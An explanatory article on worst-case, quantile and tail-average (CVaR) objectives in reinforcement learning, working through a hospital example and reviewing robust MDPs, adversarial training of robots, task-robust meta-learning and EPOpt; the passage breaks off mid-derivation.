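# Worst-case and tail-average objectives in reinforcement learning, and what to optimise when some failures cannot be avoided

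## Tasks, returns and three ways to score a policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its applications include the control of cooling plants, chatbots, driving and medical treatment. In many of them, the agent faces more than one version of its environment. Cooling plants differ between buildings, and patients with the same diagnosis respond differently to the same drug. Some versions are harder than others, so a way of acting that does well on most of them may do badly on a few.

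Training such an agent requires turning this mixed record into a single score to maximise. The standard score is the average over all versions. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) notes that a high average may not be enough commercially, since potential clients may stay away if 10% of clients report poor performance. There are two more cautious scores. One is the result on the single worst version, and maximising it is called the max-min objective. The other is the average over some worst fraction of versions, such as the worst fifth, and is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

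### Tasks and task values

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. In medicine, the state might be the patient's condition today and the action a dose. The probabilities would then be the chances that the patient improves or gets worse by tomorrow. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the patient's earlier history.

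A policy is a rule that chooses an action, or assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, sometimes with less weight on later rewards, and higher is better.

A task is one version of the environment. In the set-up that Greenberg and colleagues use, all tasks share the same states and actions but differ in their rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. Each task has a probability, and nobody tells the agent which task it faces. The agent can still form a belief about the task as it acts, because the policy takes the history of earlier states, actions and rewards as an input. If each task is a patient, for example, a single policy can treat a frail patient differently from a robust one once the observations distinguish them. But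 the designer has to choose the policy before knowing which patient it will treat.

The task value is a policy's expected return on a given task. Each policy therefore has one task value for each task, and each scoring rule reduces these values to a single number.

An invented example shows the differences. A hospital must choose one treatment policy for three types of patient. Returns range from 0 (death) to 100. Policy A works very well for ordinary patients but poorly for frail ones. Policy B works somewhat less well for ordinary patients but much better for frail ones. Policy C barely treats anyone.

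| Patient type | Share of patients | Value under A | Value under B | Value under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreatable | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frail | 15% | 20 | 60 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 80% | 90 | 75 | 10 |

### Hard tasks and bad luck

A low return can result from a hard task or from bad luck on an easy one. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) illustrates the difference with a navigation system for automated taxis. At the start of each day, the system does not know how heavy the traffic is. This uncertainty about the task, called epistemic uncertainty, shrinks as the taxis learn which roads are busy. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings also add delays that vary by chance from trip to trip. This chance within the task, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however well the system knows the city. The direct route through the centre has the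 best expected journey time, but bad traffic and a run of red lights occasionally combine to make a trip extremely long.

How much each cause matters depends on the application. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) argues that systems in fields such as autonomous driving are nearly deterministic, and that most of the uncertainty comes from missing information about the environment. Its version of CVaR therefore takes the expected return in each possible environment, then averages the worst of those expectations. Greenberg and colleagues do the same with tasks. Rigter and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the total return, so that hard tasks and bad luck both count.

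Task values are expectations, so they do not show how much returns vary by chance within a task. Policy B has a value of 60 on frail patients, which could mean that every frail patient ends up at exactly 60, or that four in ten die and the other six reach 100. A score built on task values treats these two situations as equal, although a hospital might not. For the untreatable patients, an expected return of 0 can only mean that all of them die, because no return is below 0.

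### Mean, minimum and quantile

The mean weights each task's value by that task's probability. For policy A this gives 0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.80 × 90 = 75. The same calculation gives 69 for policy B and 8.75 for policy C.

The minimum is the lowest task value on the list. The task probabilities don't affect it, except when someone decides which tasks belong on the list. The max-min objective selects the policy with the highest minimum. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this rule in decision theory, where it applies to losses. The "risk" in his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) is already an expected loss (plus the expected cost of gathering data) under one possible state of the world, so it corresponds to a task value with the sign reversed. The minimax rule chooses the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. Wald thought it was, in general, a reasonable solution when a prior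 distribution over the states "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". In the hospital, the minimum is 0 under all three policies because no treatment saves the untreatable patients.

The α-quantile of the task values is the lowest value z such that tasks with values of z or less have a total probability of at least α. The untreatable and the frail together make up exactly 20% of patients, so at α = 0.20 the quantile is 20 for policy A, 60 for policy B and 5 for policy C. In finance, this quantity is called value at risk, or VaR.

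The weakness of a quantile as a score is that it ignores how bad outcomes are below the cut-off. If a new drug lifted the untreatable patients from 0 to 40 under policy B, the 0.20-quantile would stay at 60. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, note that the largest loss can likewise grow a great deal without changing VaR. They add that a score that ignores the extreme tail may hold up better on new data when that tail is poorly modelled.

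### The tail average

CVaR is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is the tail level. To compute it for a list of tasks, sort the tasks by value and take them from the lowest up until their probabilities add up to α. Then average their values, weighting each by its share of the tail. For policy B at α = 0.20, the tail consists of the 5% untreatable and the 15% frail, so CVaR is (0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 60) / 0.20 = 45. CVaR is 15 for policy A and 3.75 for policy C. The drug that left policy B's quantile at 60 would raise its CVaR from 45 to 55.

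The tail often includes only part of a task's probability. At α = 0.10 it holds all the untreatable patients but only a third of the frail, so the CVaR of policy B is (0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 60) / 0.10 = 30. Sarykalin and colleagues work through a similar case with six equally likely losses and a tail probability of 5/12. The two largest losses count in full and the third largest counts by half, so their weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

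This splitting is easy to miss, because many papers, including that of Greenberg and colleagues, define CVaR as the mean of all values at or below the α-quantile. Applied to policy B at α = 0.10, that formula takes in every frail patient and gives 45 instead of 30. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, found that most of the competing definitions agree when the distribution is continuous and can part ways when it has jumps, as any short list of tasks does. A definition that works in both cases, and which Rigter and colleagues use, averages the quantiles themselves. With q(γ) for the quantile at level γ, it reads

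CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(γ) dγ.

An equivalent form does without quantiles altogether. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, start from it. For a random value V and any threshold b,

CVaR(α) = the maximum over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − V, 0)] }.

The expectation is the average amount by which V falls short of b. For policy B at α = 0.20 and b = 60, only the untreatable patients fall short, by 60 points each, so the expected shortfall is 0.05 × 60 = 3. The formula then gives 60 − 3/0.20 = 45, as before, and no other threshold gives a higher value. CVaR also equals the lowest mean return that can be obtained by reweighting the tasks without multiplying any task's probability by more than 1/α.

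The measure comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proposed that investors minimise it instead of VaR, which has several flaws. For example, the VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. They said the method would also work outside finance. Financial writers usually count losses, so their bad tail is at the top of the distribution, and they give the level as the fraction of outcomes outside that tail. The levels Rockafellar and Uryasev mention as common, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, correspond to α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 here. Capital rules from the Bank for International Settlements require banks that use their own risk models to calculate the same measure daily, under the name "expected shortfall", at the 97.5th percentile, or α = 0.025.

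The tail average can differ depending on whether it is taken over individual returns or task values. Suppose that under policy B four in ten frail patients die and the rest reach 100, while every ordinary patient scores exactly 75. Deaths then make up 11% of all returns: the untreatable 5% and another 6% from among the frail. The worst fifth of individual returns consists of these deaths and some ordinary patients at 75, so its average is 0.09 × 75 / 0.20 = 33.75. The CVaR of the task values is still 45. Chance within tasks can lower the tail average of returns below that of task values but never raise it above. In what follows, CVaR means CVaR of task values unless returns are mentioned.

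The tail level α moves CVaR between the mean and the worst case. At α = 1 the tail contains every task, and CVaR is the mean. As α approaches 0, Wang and colleagues note, CVaR tends to the worst case, in effect the lowest value that has any probability of occurring. With a short list of tasks, CVaR already equals the worst case once α is no larger than the probability of the worst task, because only that task is left in the tail. In the hospital example this happens at α = 0.05.

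| Tail level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less (the minimum) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 15 | 45 | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 63 | 7.5 |
| 0.60 | 65 | 65 | 7.9 |
| 1 (the mean) | 75 | 69 | 8.75 |

Policy B has the highest CVaR at every tail level α between 0.05 and 0.60. Above 0.60, the average includes enough ordinary patients that policy A scores higher. A hospital that maximises the mean will therefore choose policy A, and one that maximises CVaR at α = 0.20 will choose policy B. A hospital that looks only at the minimum has no reason to prefer either to policy C.

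## The case for optimising the worst task

The hospital's three policies tie at a minimum expected return of 0 only because of the untreatable patients. If the hospital refers those patients to palliative care, its treatment policy has to cover only frail and ordinary patients. The minimum is then 20 under policy A, 60 under policy B and 5 under policy C. The max-min objective selects B, which guarantees an expected return of at least 60 for either type of patient.

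### What the guarantee covers

Max-min selects policy B whatever share of patients is frail, but the choice by the mean depends on that share. About 16% of the remaining patients are frail, and at that share policy A has the higher mean, 79 against 73. Policy A does 40 points worse than B on each frail patient and 15 points better on each ordinary one, so B has the higher mean once more than 27% of patients are frail. A hospital that chose its policy from the records of a young city, and then opened a clinic in a town of pensioners, could exceed that share without noticing. If each type of patient has a value of at least 60, any mix of the two also averages at least 60. Wald defended the minimax rule for this situation, in which nobody can supply a trustworthy prior.

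Max-min also protects small groups as much as large ones, because the minimum does not depend on a group's size. The mean does. If the frail were only 1% of patients, the 40 points each of them loses under policy A would lower the mean by 0.4, and a half-point gain for everyone else would more than offset that. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) gives facial recognition across demographic groups as an application in which poor worst-case performance is unacceptable.

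Their other example is fingerprint recognition in security systems, where the minimum also matters because intruders look for the attempt most likely to succeed. If a system fails on one rare kind of print, intruders who discover this will present that kind more often. Frequencies measured before deployment are then a poor guide, because they change in response to the policy's weaknesses.

### Robust Markov decision processes

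The standard model for this kind of guarantee is the robust Markov decision process. In place of one set of transition probabilities, the designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 containing all the transition probabilities that seem plausible. Writing J(π, P) for the expected return of policy π when the transition probabilities are P, the objective is

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ].

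Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, trace this formulation to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. For a finite list of n tasks, with J_i(π) as the value of policy π on task i, it becomes

max over π of [ min over i of J_i(π) ].

The list plays the part of a small uncertainty set, although its tasks may differ in their rewards as well as their transition probabilities.

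Designers often estimate the uncertainty set from data, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. Grand-Clément (2026) states in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the policy is at least as likely to achieve its calculated worst-case return or better as the set is to contain the true transition probabilities. If the method for building the set captures the true probabilities in 95% of samples, the guarantee holds in at least 95% of them. The calculation doesn't require a prior over environments.

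A policy that prepares for the worst case can still learn which case it is in. One of Grand-Clément's examples works as a medical story. At each visit a doctor chooses between two drugs. One always leads to a good month and the other always to a bad month, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, since a fixed choice might be the bad drug every time. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, sees the result, and prescribes the good drug from then on. With a discount factor γ per time step, and two time steps from one visit to the next, the worst-case returns are

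- without memory: γ / (2(1 − γ²))
- with memory: γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)).

At γ = 0.9 these come to 2.37 and 4.29, out of a possible 4.74 for a doctor who knew the good drug from the start. The policy with memory gains so much because the worst case is one of two environments, and the environment stays the same from visit to visit.

### From the worst task to a two-player game

Training directly on the minimum is awkward. At any moment only the lowest task counts, and a small change in the policy can hand that position to a different task. A simple identity offers a way round this. For any task values v₁, …, vₙ,

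min over i of v_i = min over w of Σ w_i v_i,

where the weights w_i are non-negative and sum to 1. A weighted average cannot lie below its lowest entry, and it equals that entry when all the weight sits there. The max-min objective therefore becomes

max over π of [ min over w of Σ w_i J_i(π) ].

Max-min optimisation is a game between a learner, who chooses the policy, and an adversary, who chooses how much weight each task gets. While the weights stay fixed, the learner is maximising an ordinary weighted average, which standard training methods can do. CVaR is the same game, except that the adversary may not multiply any task's probability by more than 1/α. Max-min has no such limit, so it doesn't need task probabilities.

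In the hospital example, the game might start with weights equal to the patient shares, 16% frail and 84% ordinary. The learner picks policy A. Frail patients do worse under A, so the adversary moves weight towards them, and once their weight passes 27% the learner switches to policy B. Frail patients are still worse off under B, at 60 against 75, so their weight keeps growing. The learner stays with B, and the weighted average falls towards the guaranteed 60.

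### Shifting weight to the hardest tasks

Collins and colleagues used this game for meta-learning, which trains a model to pick up new tasks from a few examples. They started from a popular method called MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning. MAML searches for initial parameters from which a single step of gradient descent on a new problem's examples already gives a good model. The standard version minimises the average loss after that step. The task-robust version minimises the loss on the worst task, where a task is a family of similar problems, such as telling apart the characters of one alphabet. Training runs as follows:

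1. Give each of the n tasks a weight of 1/n.
2. Draw a batch of tasks at random, all with equal probability, and one problem from each.
3. For each problem, take one gradient step on its few training examples and measure the loss on other examples.
4. Adjust the initial parameters to lower these losses, counting each loss in proportion to its task's weight.
5. Raise the weight of each sampled task in proportion to its loss, then shift and clip all the weights so that they are non-negative and sum to 1 again.
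6. Return to step 2.

When the losses are convex in the parameters, the number of gradient calculations needed to come within ε of the solution grows as 1/ε², the best possible rate for such problems. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Collins and colleagues prove only that the method gets close to a stationary point, with the number of calculations growing as 1/ε⁵.

In the first experiment, a small neural network had to fit sine waves from 5 or 10 points. Each task was a narrow band of amplitudes. The training data covered 95 easy bands with low amplitudes and 5 hard ones with high amplitudes, while the test covered all 490 bands. With 5 points, the task-robust version cut the mean squared error on the worst band from 3.89 to 2.82 but raised the average error slightly, from 1.02 to 1.09. With 10 points, the worst error fell from 2.57 to 1.68 and the average rose from 0.66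 to 0.77.

The second experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The model saw one example each of 5 or 20 characters from the same alphabet and had to classify new drawings of them. Large alphabets yield many more such problems than small ones, so they dominate the average that standard MAML optimises, and the imbalance grows with the number of characters per problem.

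| Accuracy (%) | 5 characters: MAML | 5 characters: task-robust | 20 characters: MAML | 20 characters: task-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alphabets, weighted as in MAML's training | 98.4 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 92.2 |
| Worst training alphabet | 82.4 | 95.0 | 33.9 | 82.4 |
| New alphabets, average | 93.5 | 93.1 | 67.6 | 74.3 |
| Worst new alphabet | 82.5 | 85.3 | 49.7 | 58.4 |

With 20 characters, the task-robust version scored 7 points lower than MAML on MAML's own average and 48 points higher on the worst training alphabet. It also did better on new alphabets, both in the worst case and on average. Some of these differences may come from sampling rather than the shifting weights, because MAML drew alphabets in proportion to their number of problems, while the task-robust version drew them equally. The sine-wave comparison doesn't have this complication, and there the task-robust version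 did better on the worst task and slightly worse on average.

Collins and colleagues also bound the loss on a new task, provided that it is a mixture of the training tasks with shares a₁, …, aₙ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss on the new task ≤ lowest achievable worst-task training loss + Σ a_i [ 2R_i + B√(log(n/δ) / (2m_i)) ].

Here m_i is the number of training problems from task i, B is an upper limit on the loss, and R_i measures how easily the model could fit random noise in that many problems. The bracket normally shrinks as the number of problems grows, so the bound for every mixture approaches the worst training loss. The bound doesn't explain the experimental gains on medium-amplitude sine waves and new alphabets, because those tasks are not mixtures of the low- and high-amplitude waves or old alphabets used in training.

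None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applied the same game to training language models by reinforcement learning. It modified GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The strict form of the game worked badly because nearly all the weight moved to whichever task was worst at the moment and stayed there until another became worse. As a result, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown got almost no training for long stretches.

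Their remedy makes each task's weight depend on both its reward and how fast it is improving, and a setting λ controls how much the reward counts. A high λ comes close to strict worst-task training. They also changed the sampling, because GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all the answers to it are right or all are wrong, and this happens more often on some tasks than on others. The new sampler keeps drawing questions, within a fixed budget, until each task's share of questions with both right and wrong answers matches its weight.

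On three kinds of puzzle, a model with 3 billion parameters had worst-task accuracy at least 6 percentage points above every baseline, and its average accuracy also rose. On nine tasks with a high λ, worst-task accuracy was 16 points above standard GRPO and 6 points above DAPO, a variant that discards uninformative questions. Raising λ reduced average accuracy in this experiment, so the trade-off between worst-task and average accuracy appeared only with the larger set of tasks.

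### Training against a second agent

Sometimes nobody can list every task in advance. A robot that learns to walk in a simulator may later meet ice, heavier loads or many other differences from the simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) represents these differences as extra forces on the robot. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. A second agent, the adversary, learns to apply forces that make the first agent, the protagonist, fail.

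Both agents observe the state and act at every time step, and the adversary's reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. If R(μ, ν) is the protagonist's expected return when it follows policy μ and the adversary follows ν, the goal is

max over μ of [ min over ν of R(μ, ν) ].

The protagonist trains for several rounds while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then the adversary trains against the fixed protagonist, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could learn to counter that one policy and little else. The designer decides where the adversary's forces act and how strong they can be. On a one-legged hopping robot, for instance, they act on the foot.

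The learned attacks were sometimes subtle. In one task, a cart balances a pole by moving back and forth. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, since the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per robot with the method and another 50 with the same learning algorithm but no adversary. The best policies scored as follows in tests without an adversary.

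| Simulated robot | Without adversary in training | With adversary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Training against an adversary reduced performance by at most about 1% when nothing disturbed the robots, and improved it for two of them. The method was mainly meant to help robots cope with conditions that differ from training. When the robots' mass or the friction of the ground changed, the policies trained with an adversary generally kept more of their performance. They also performed better against new adversaries trained specifically to defeat them.

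Pinto and colleagues say they are optimising CVaR, with the strength of the adversary's forces in place of the tail level α, so that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller α. But within its permitted strength the adversary still looks for the worst it can do, so the game is also a max-min problem, with the limit on force defining the uncertainty set. They report that very strong forces bias the experience the protagonist learns from and make learning unstable. If the adversary is strong enough to prevent success every time, every policy has the same minimum.

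### Restraining the adversary

Much of the work since then has tried to keep the adversary useful. *UACER*, a 2025 variant, trains several value estimators in parallel to counter the instability of alternating training. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the adversary maximise the ratio of the protagonist's total cost to the total squared force, rather than the total cost alone. Pushing harder then helps the adversary only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force.

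Lee and Lee tested the change on two balancing tasks with 20 training runs per method, applying a constant sideways force. On a double pendulum at force 4, their controller fell in 8% of episodes, while the main alternatives, including the 2017 method, fell in 54% to 100%. Training with random forces instead of a learned adversary also helped, but less. On an easier single pendulum, the new method had no clear advantage, and the 2017 method had the lowest average cost under the strongest force. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained one would do the most damage to training.

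Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, weaken the adversary when the protagonist is already in danger. Their method, RACER, computes a danger score from signs such as a low torso. The adversary's reward is the negative of the sum of the protagonist's reward and this score, so the adversary is penalised for keeping the robot close to falling. They reason that a robot pushed over repeatedly has few chances to learn to walk. On a walking task, the protagonist earned higher returns when the adversary attacked less in dangerous states than when it ignored the danger, and lower returns when it attacked more.

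RACER also penalises large disagreements between the underlying algorithm's two estimates of each action's value. The algorithm uses the lower estimate to avoid optimism, but under attack the two can differ so much that using the lower one makes the protagonist too pessimistic.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RACER scored 300 on a walking task and 310 on a running task, compared with 258 and 268 for the 2017 method. Both methods scored about 498 on balancing a pole. RACER led by 190 to 153 on a hopping task, but this is weak evidence because the standard deviation across five runs was 191. The walking and running results also varied considerably between runs, so they favour RACER only tentatively. If they are reliable, a policy can do better against a worst-case adversary after training with a milder one.

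Training against a learned adversary doesn't provide the guarantee of an exactly solved max-min problem, because it may not find the strongest attack or the best defence. Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust methods, including the 2017 one, on 273 combinations of disturbances. The robust methods outperformed standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

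### Over-caution and the choice of uncertainty set

Critics usually object that max-min is too cautious. Every ordinary patient does 15 points worse under policy B than under policy A, and a designer who lists one very unlikely kind of patient may end up with a policy determined entirely by that kind. Defenders reply that the objective's caution depends on the uncertainty set the designer chooses.

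The shape of the set matters as well as its size. In the simplest construction, which *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. It can then combine the worst possibility for each, even if no real environment has all these faults at once. For example, a patient might respond as badly as possible to every drug at every stage of illness. Sets that link the choices rule out such combinations. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) studies sets that link the actions available in each state, and notes that this limits conservatism and typically produces better policies.

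*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) shows how much the shape of the uncertainty set can affect worst-case return by evaluating one fixed policy under two kinds of set. In the first, the adversary chooses separately for each state. In the second, a few common factors drive the transitions in all states, so a change in one factor affects many states together. In three settings, the policy's worst-case return was 45.8, 37.4 and 31.5 with the first kind of set, and 50.3, 41.7 and 35.6 with the second. Because the policy was the same, the difference of about a tenth came from the shape of the set.

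Recent papers fit uncertainty sets to what the designer knows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) forms the set from mixtures of several candidate models. If the candidates are similar, the set is small and the resulting policy is only mildly cautious, but the policy becomes more cautious as the candidates differ more. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses data to learn sets with statistical guarantees. These sets are much tighter than the usual separate interval for each probability, although the tightest are also the hardest to compute with.

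The reply works best where data or physical knowledge can shrink the set without excluding the true environment. Where they can't, a designer who wants a less cautious policy has to leave out environments that might be real, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. Deciding which ones to leave out usually means judging how likely they are.

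## The case for averaging the worst tail

CVaR uses such judgements directly. An unlikely task can stay on the list, because its share of the tail depends on its probability.

Suppose the hospital that treats only frail and ordinary patients discovers that one patient in 10,000 has a metabolic disorder. These patients have a value of 4 under policies A and B, and 10 under policy C. The minimum is then 4 under A and B, and 5 under C, where frail patients are the worst off. Max-min therefore selects policy C, which barely treats anyone. Under C, each frail patient is 55 points worse off than under B and each ordinary patient 65 points worse off, while one patient in 10,000 is 6 points better off. At α = 0.20, patients with the disorder make up only 0.05% of the tail. They lower the CVaR of policy B by 0.03, to 63.12, which is still far above that of A (about 35) and C (about 6).

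Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, make the same argument against an earlier max-min method for training agents in a simulator. That method did not account for how likely each simulator setting was, so an extremely unlikely one could determine the agent's behaviour. Their alternative minimises the average loss while keeping the CVaR of the loss below a chosen limit. On simulated robots, it did better in the worst case than training on the average alone, and better on average than training on the worst case alone.

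The tail level α also lets the designer choose how cautious to be. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *ACReL* that non-experts who help design a safety-critical system can easily understand CVaR. A hospital board, for example, can debate whether to judge a policy by the worst-off fifth of patients or the worst-off twentieth. Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) warn in *CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits* that the right level may be hard to determine, and that more extreme levels focus on increasingly unlikely events. The choice doesn't always need to be precise, though. In the original hospital, with its untreatable patients, policy B has the highest CVaR at every level between 0.05 and 0.60.

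### What a quantile misses

A quantile also takes account of probabilities and has an adjustable level, but maximising it can be dangerous. At α = 0.25, the quantile in the original hospital is 90 under policy A and 75 under policy B, so maximising it selects A. If every frail patient died under A, the quantile would still be 90, while the CVaR at the same level would fall from 30 to 18. An agent trained to maximise the quantile therefore has no reason to treat frail patients, and would abandon them for a slight improvement among ordinary patients.

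Quantiles can also jump. At α = 0.20, the quantile is 60 under B and 20 under A. At α = 0.21, it is 75 under B and 90 under A, which reverses the choice. A small error in the estimated share of frail patients could also reverse it. Over the same step, CVaR rises only from 45 to 46.4 under B and from 15 to 18.6 under A. Sarykalin and colleagues note that, for discrete distributions, VaR can jump as the level changes, while CVaR is continuous. They also note that investors who sell "naked" options, without holding anything to offset the risk, face a very small chance of extremely high losses, which may lie beyond the cut-off and so not affect VaR.

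### A formula for optimising the tail

Computing CVaR from its definition requires finding the quantile first, and the quantile changes whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this problem with the threshold formula given earlier, in which CVaR is the maximum of b − E[max(b − V, 0)] / α over all thresholds b.

Raising b by one point increases the first term by one point and the second term by the probability of a value below b, divided by α. The whole expression therefore rises while that probability is less than α and falls once it exceeds α, so the peak is at the α-quantile. For policy B at α = 0.20, the expression is 37.5 at b = 50, 45 at b = 60 and 25 at b = 80. It stays at 45 between b = 60 and b = 75 because exactly 20% of patients have values below any threshold in between.

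The formula's main use is in optimisation. A designer can search for the best policy and the best threshold together, since

max over π of CVaR(α) = max over π and b of { b − E[max(b − V, 0)] / α }.

For a fixed b, the best policy has the smallest average shortfall below b. With b = 60, the average shortfall is 3 under policy B, 9 under A and 51.25 under C. The average shortfall is an ordinary expectation, so an average over random samples can approximate it. Optimising a quantile from samples is harder, because many solutions can look better than their neighbours without being the best overall.

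Rockafellar and Uryasev proved their results for distributions without jumps. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete distributions, such as one over a list of patient types. In finance, the loss is often a convex function of the investments, so any local minimum in the joint search is also a global minimum. There is generally no such guarantee for neural-network policies.

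### EPOpt and the worst simulated episodes

An early method for training neural-network policies on CVaR came from robotics. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, wanted to train robots in a simulator whose physics never quite matches reality. They described CVaR as a softer version of the max-min objective. The designer supplies a probability distribution over physical parameters, such as mass and friction, and each combination of parameters is a task. The other inputs are a starting policy, the number of iterations, the number N of episodes per iteration and the tail level α. Each iteration runs as follows:

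1. Draw a set of physical parameters from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in a simulator with those parameters, and record the trajectory, meaning the sequence of states, actions and rewards.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are N trajectories.
4. Compute the α-quantile of their returns.
5. Keep the trajectories with returns at or below the quantile, and discard the rest.
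6. Improve the policy by one step of a standard training method, using only the trajectories kept.

With N = 240 and α = 0.10, each update used the 24 trajectories with the lowest returns. Rajeswaran and colleagues wrote their objective as the CVaR of task values. But the algorithm runs only one episode for each set of physics parameters and ranks the individual returns, so an episode can fall in the tail because of either an unlucky start or difficult physics.

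The first test used a simulated one-legged hopper whose torso varied in mass. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained three policies with a standard method called TRPO, one each at masses of 3, 6 and 9. These policies became unstable at even slightly different masses, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. An EPOpt policy, trained at α = 0.10 on masses scattered around 6, succeeded at almost every mass from 3 to 9. It performed almost as well as the TRPO policies did at the masses they were trained on.

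The researchers then varied the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia together, and tested policies on a grid of combinations. For comparison, they trained one policy with each parameter fixed at its average.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average parameters only | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied parameters, α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
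| Varied parameters, α = 0.50 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Varied parameters, α = 0.20 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Varied parameters, α = 0.10 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Varied parameters, α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Much of the improvement came simply from varying the parameters during training. Even at α = 1, where EPOpt optimises the plain average, this nearly doubled the mean and more than tripled the 10th percentile. Lowering α to 0.10 then doubled the 10th percentile and reduced the mean by only 5%. Lowering it further to 0.05 barely raised the 5th percentile and reduced both the 10th percentile and the mean. The results at α = 0.50 don't fit the pattern, because the lowest percentiles were worse than at α = 1. On a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the policy trained at α = 0.10 also performed well across the range of parameters.

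EPOpt also gave some protection against variation that the designer had left out of training. In another hopper experiment, the torso mass was fixed at 6 during training, and only friction, damping and inertia varied. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training.

If the true parameters lie far from the designer's distribution, EPOpt can update the distribution after each real episode and retrain. In a simulated test, the hopper could move forward without falling after 5 episodes in the target environment, and had learned a good policy after 11. Rajeswaran and colleagues estimate that TRPO would need more than 20,000 episodes there to do as well from a random start.

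Training became unstable when α was small from the start. The underlying method makes trajectories with high returns more likely and those with low returns less likely. A policy trained on only the worst tenth of trajectories learns mostly what to avoid. An untrained hopper also has to learn how to hop well, and the best examples are in the discarded trajectories. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained with α = 1 for 100 iterations and switched to the smaller α for the next 100.

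### A max-min game with a limited adversary

EPOpt uses the worst of the trajectories it randomly samples. The alternative is to let an adversary make bad outcomes more common, as in the max-min game over task weights, but only up to a limit that depends on α.

Let p_i be the probability of task i and v_i its value under some policy. The adversary replaces the probabilities with weights w_i that sum to 1, and no weight may exceed p_i/α. To minimise the weighted average value, it gives the worst task the largest weight allowed, then the next-worst, and so on until the weights sum to 1. They do so when the original probabilities of those tasks add up to α, so the weighted average is the average over the worst fraction α, which is CVaR.

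For policy B at α = 0.20, the adversary may multiply each probability by up to 5. It can raise the share of untreatable patients from 5% to 25% and that of frail patients from 15% to 75%, which reduces the share of ordinary patients to zero. The average is then 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 60 = 45.

A short calculation connects this game to the threshold formula. For any permitted weights and any threshold b,

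Σ w_i v_i ≥ b − Σ w_i max(b − v_i, 0) ≥ b − (1/α) Σ p_i max(b − v_i, 0).

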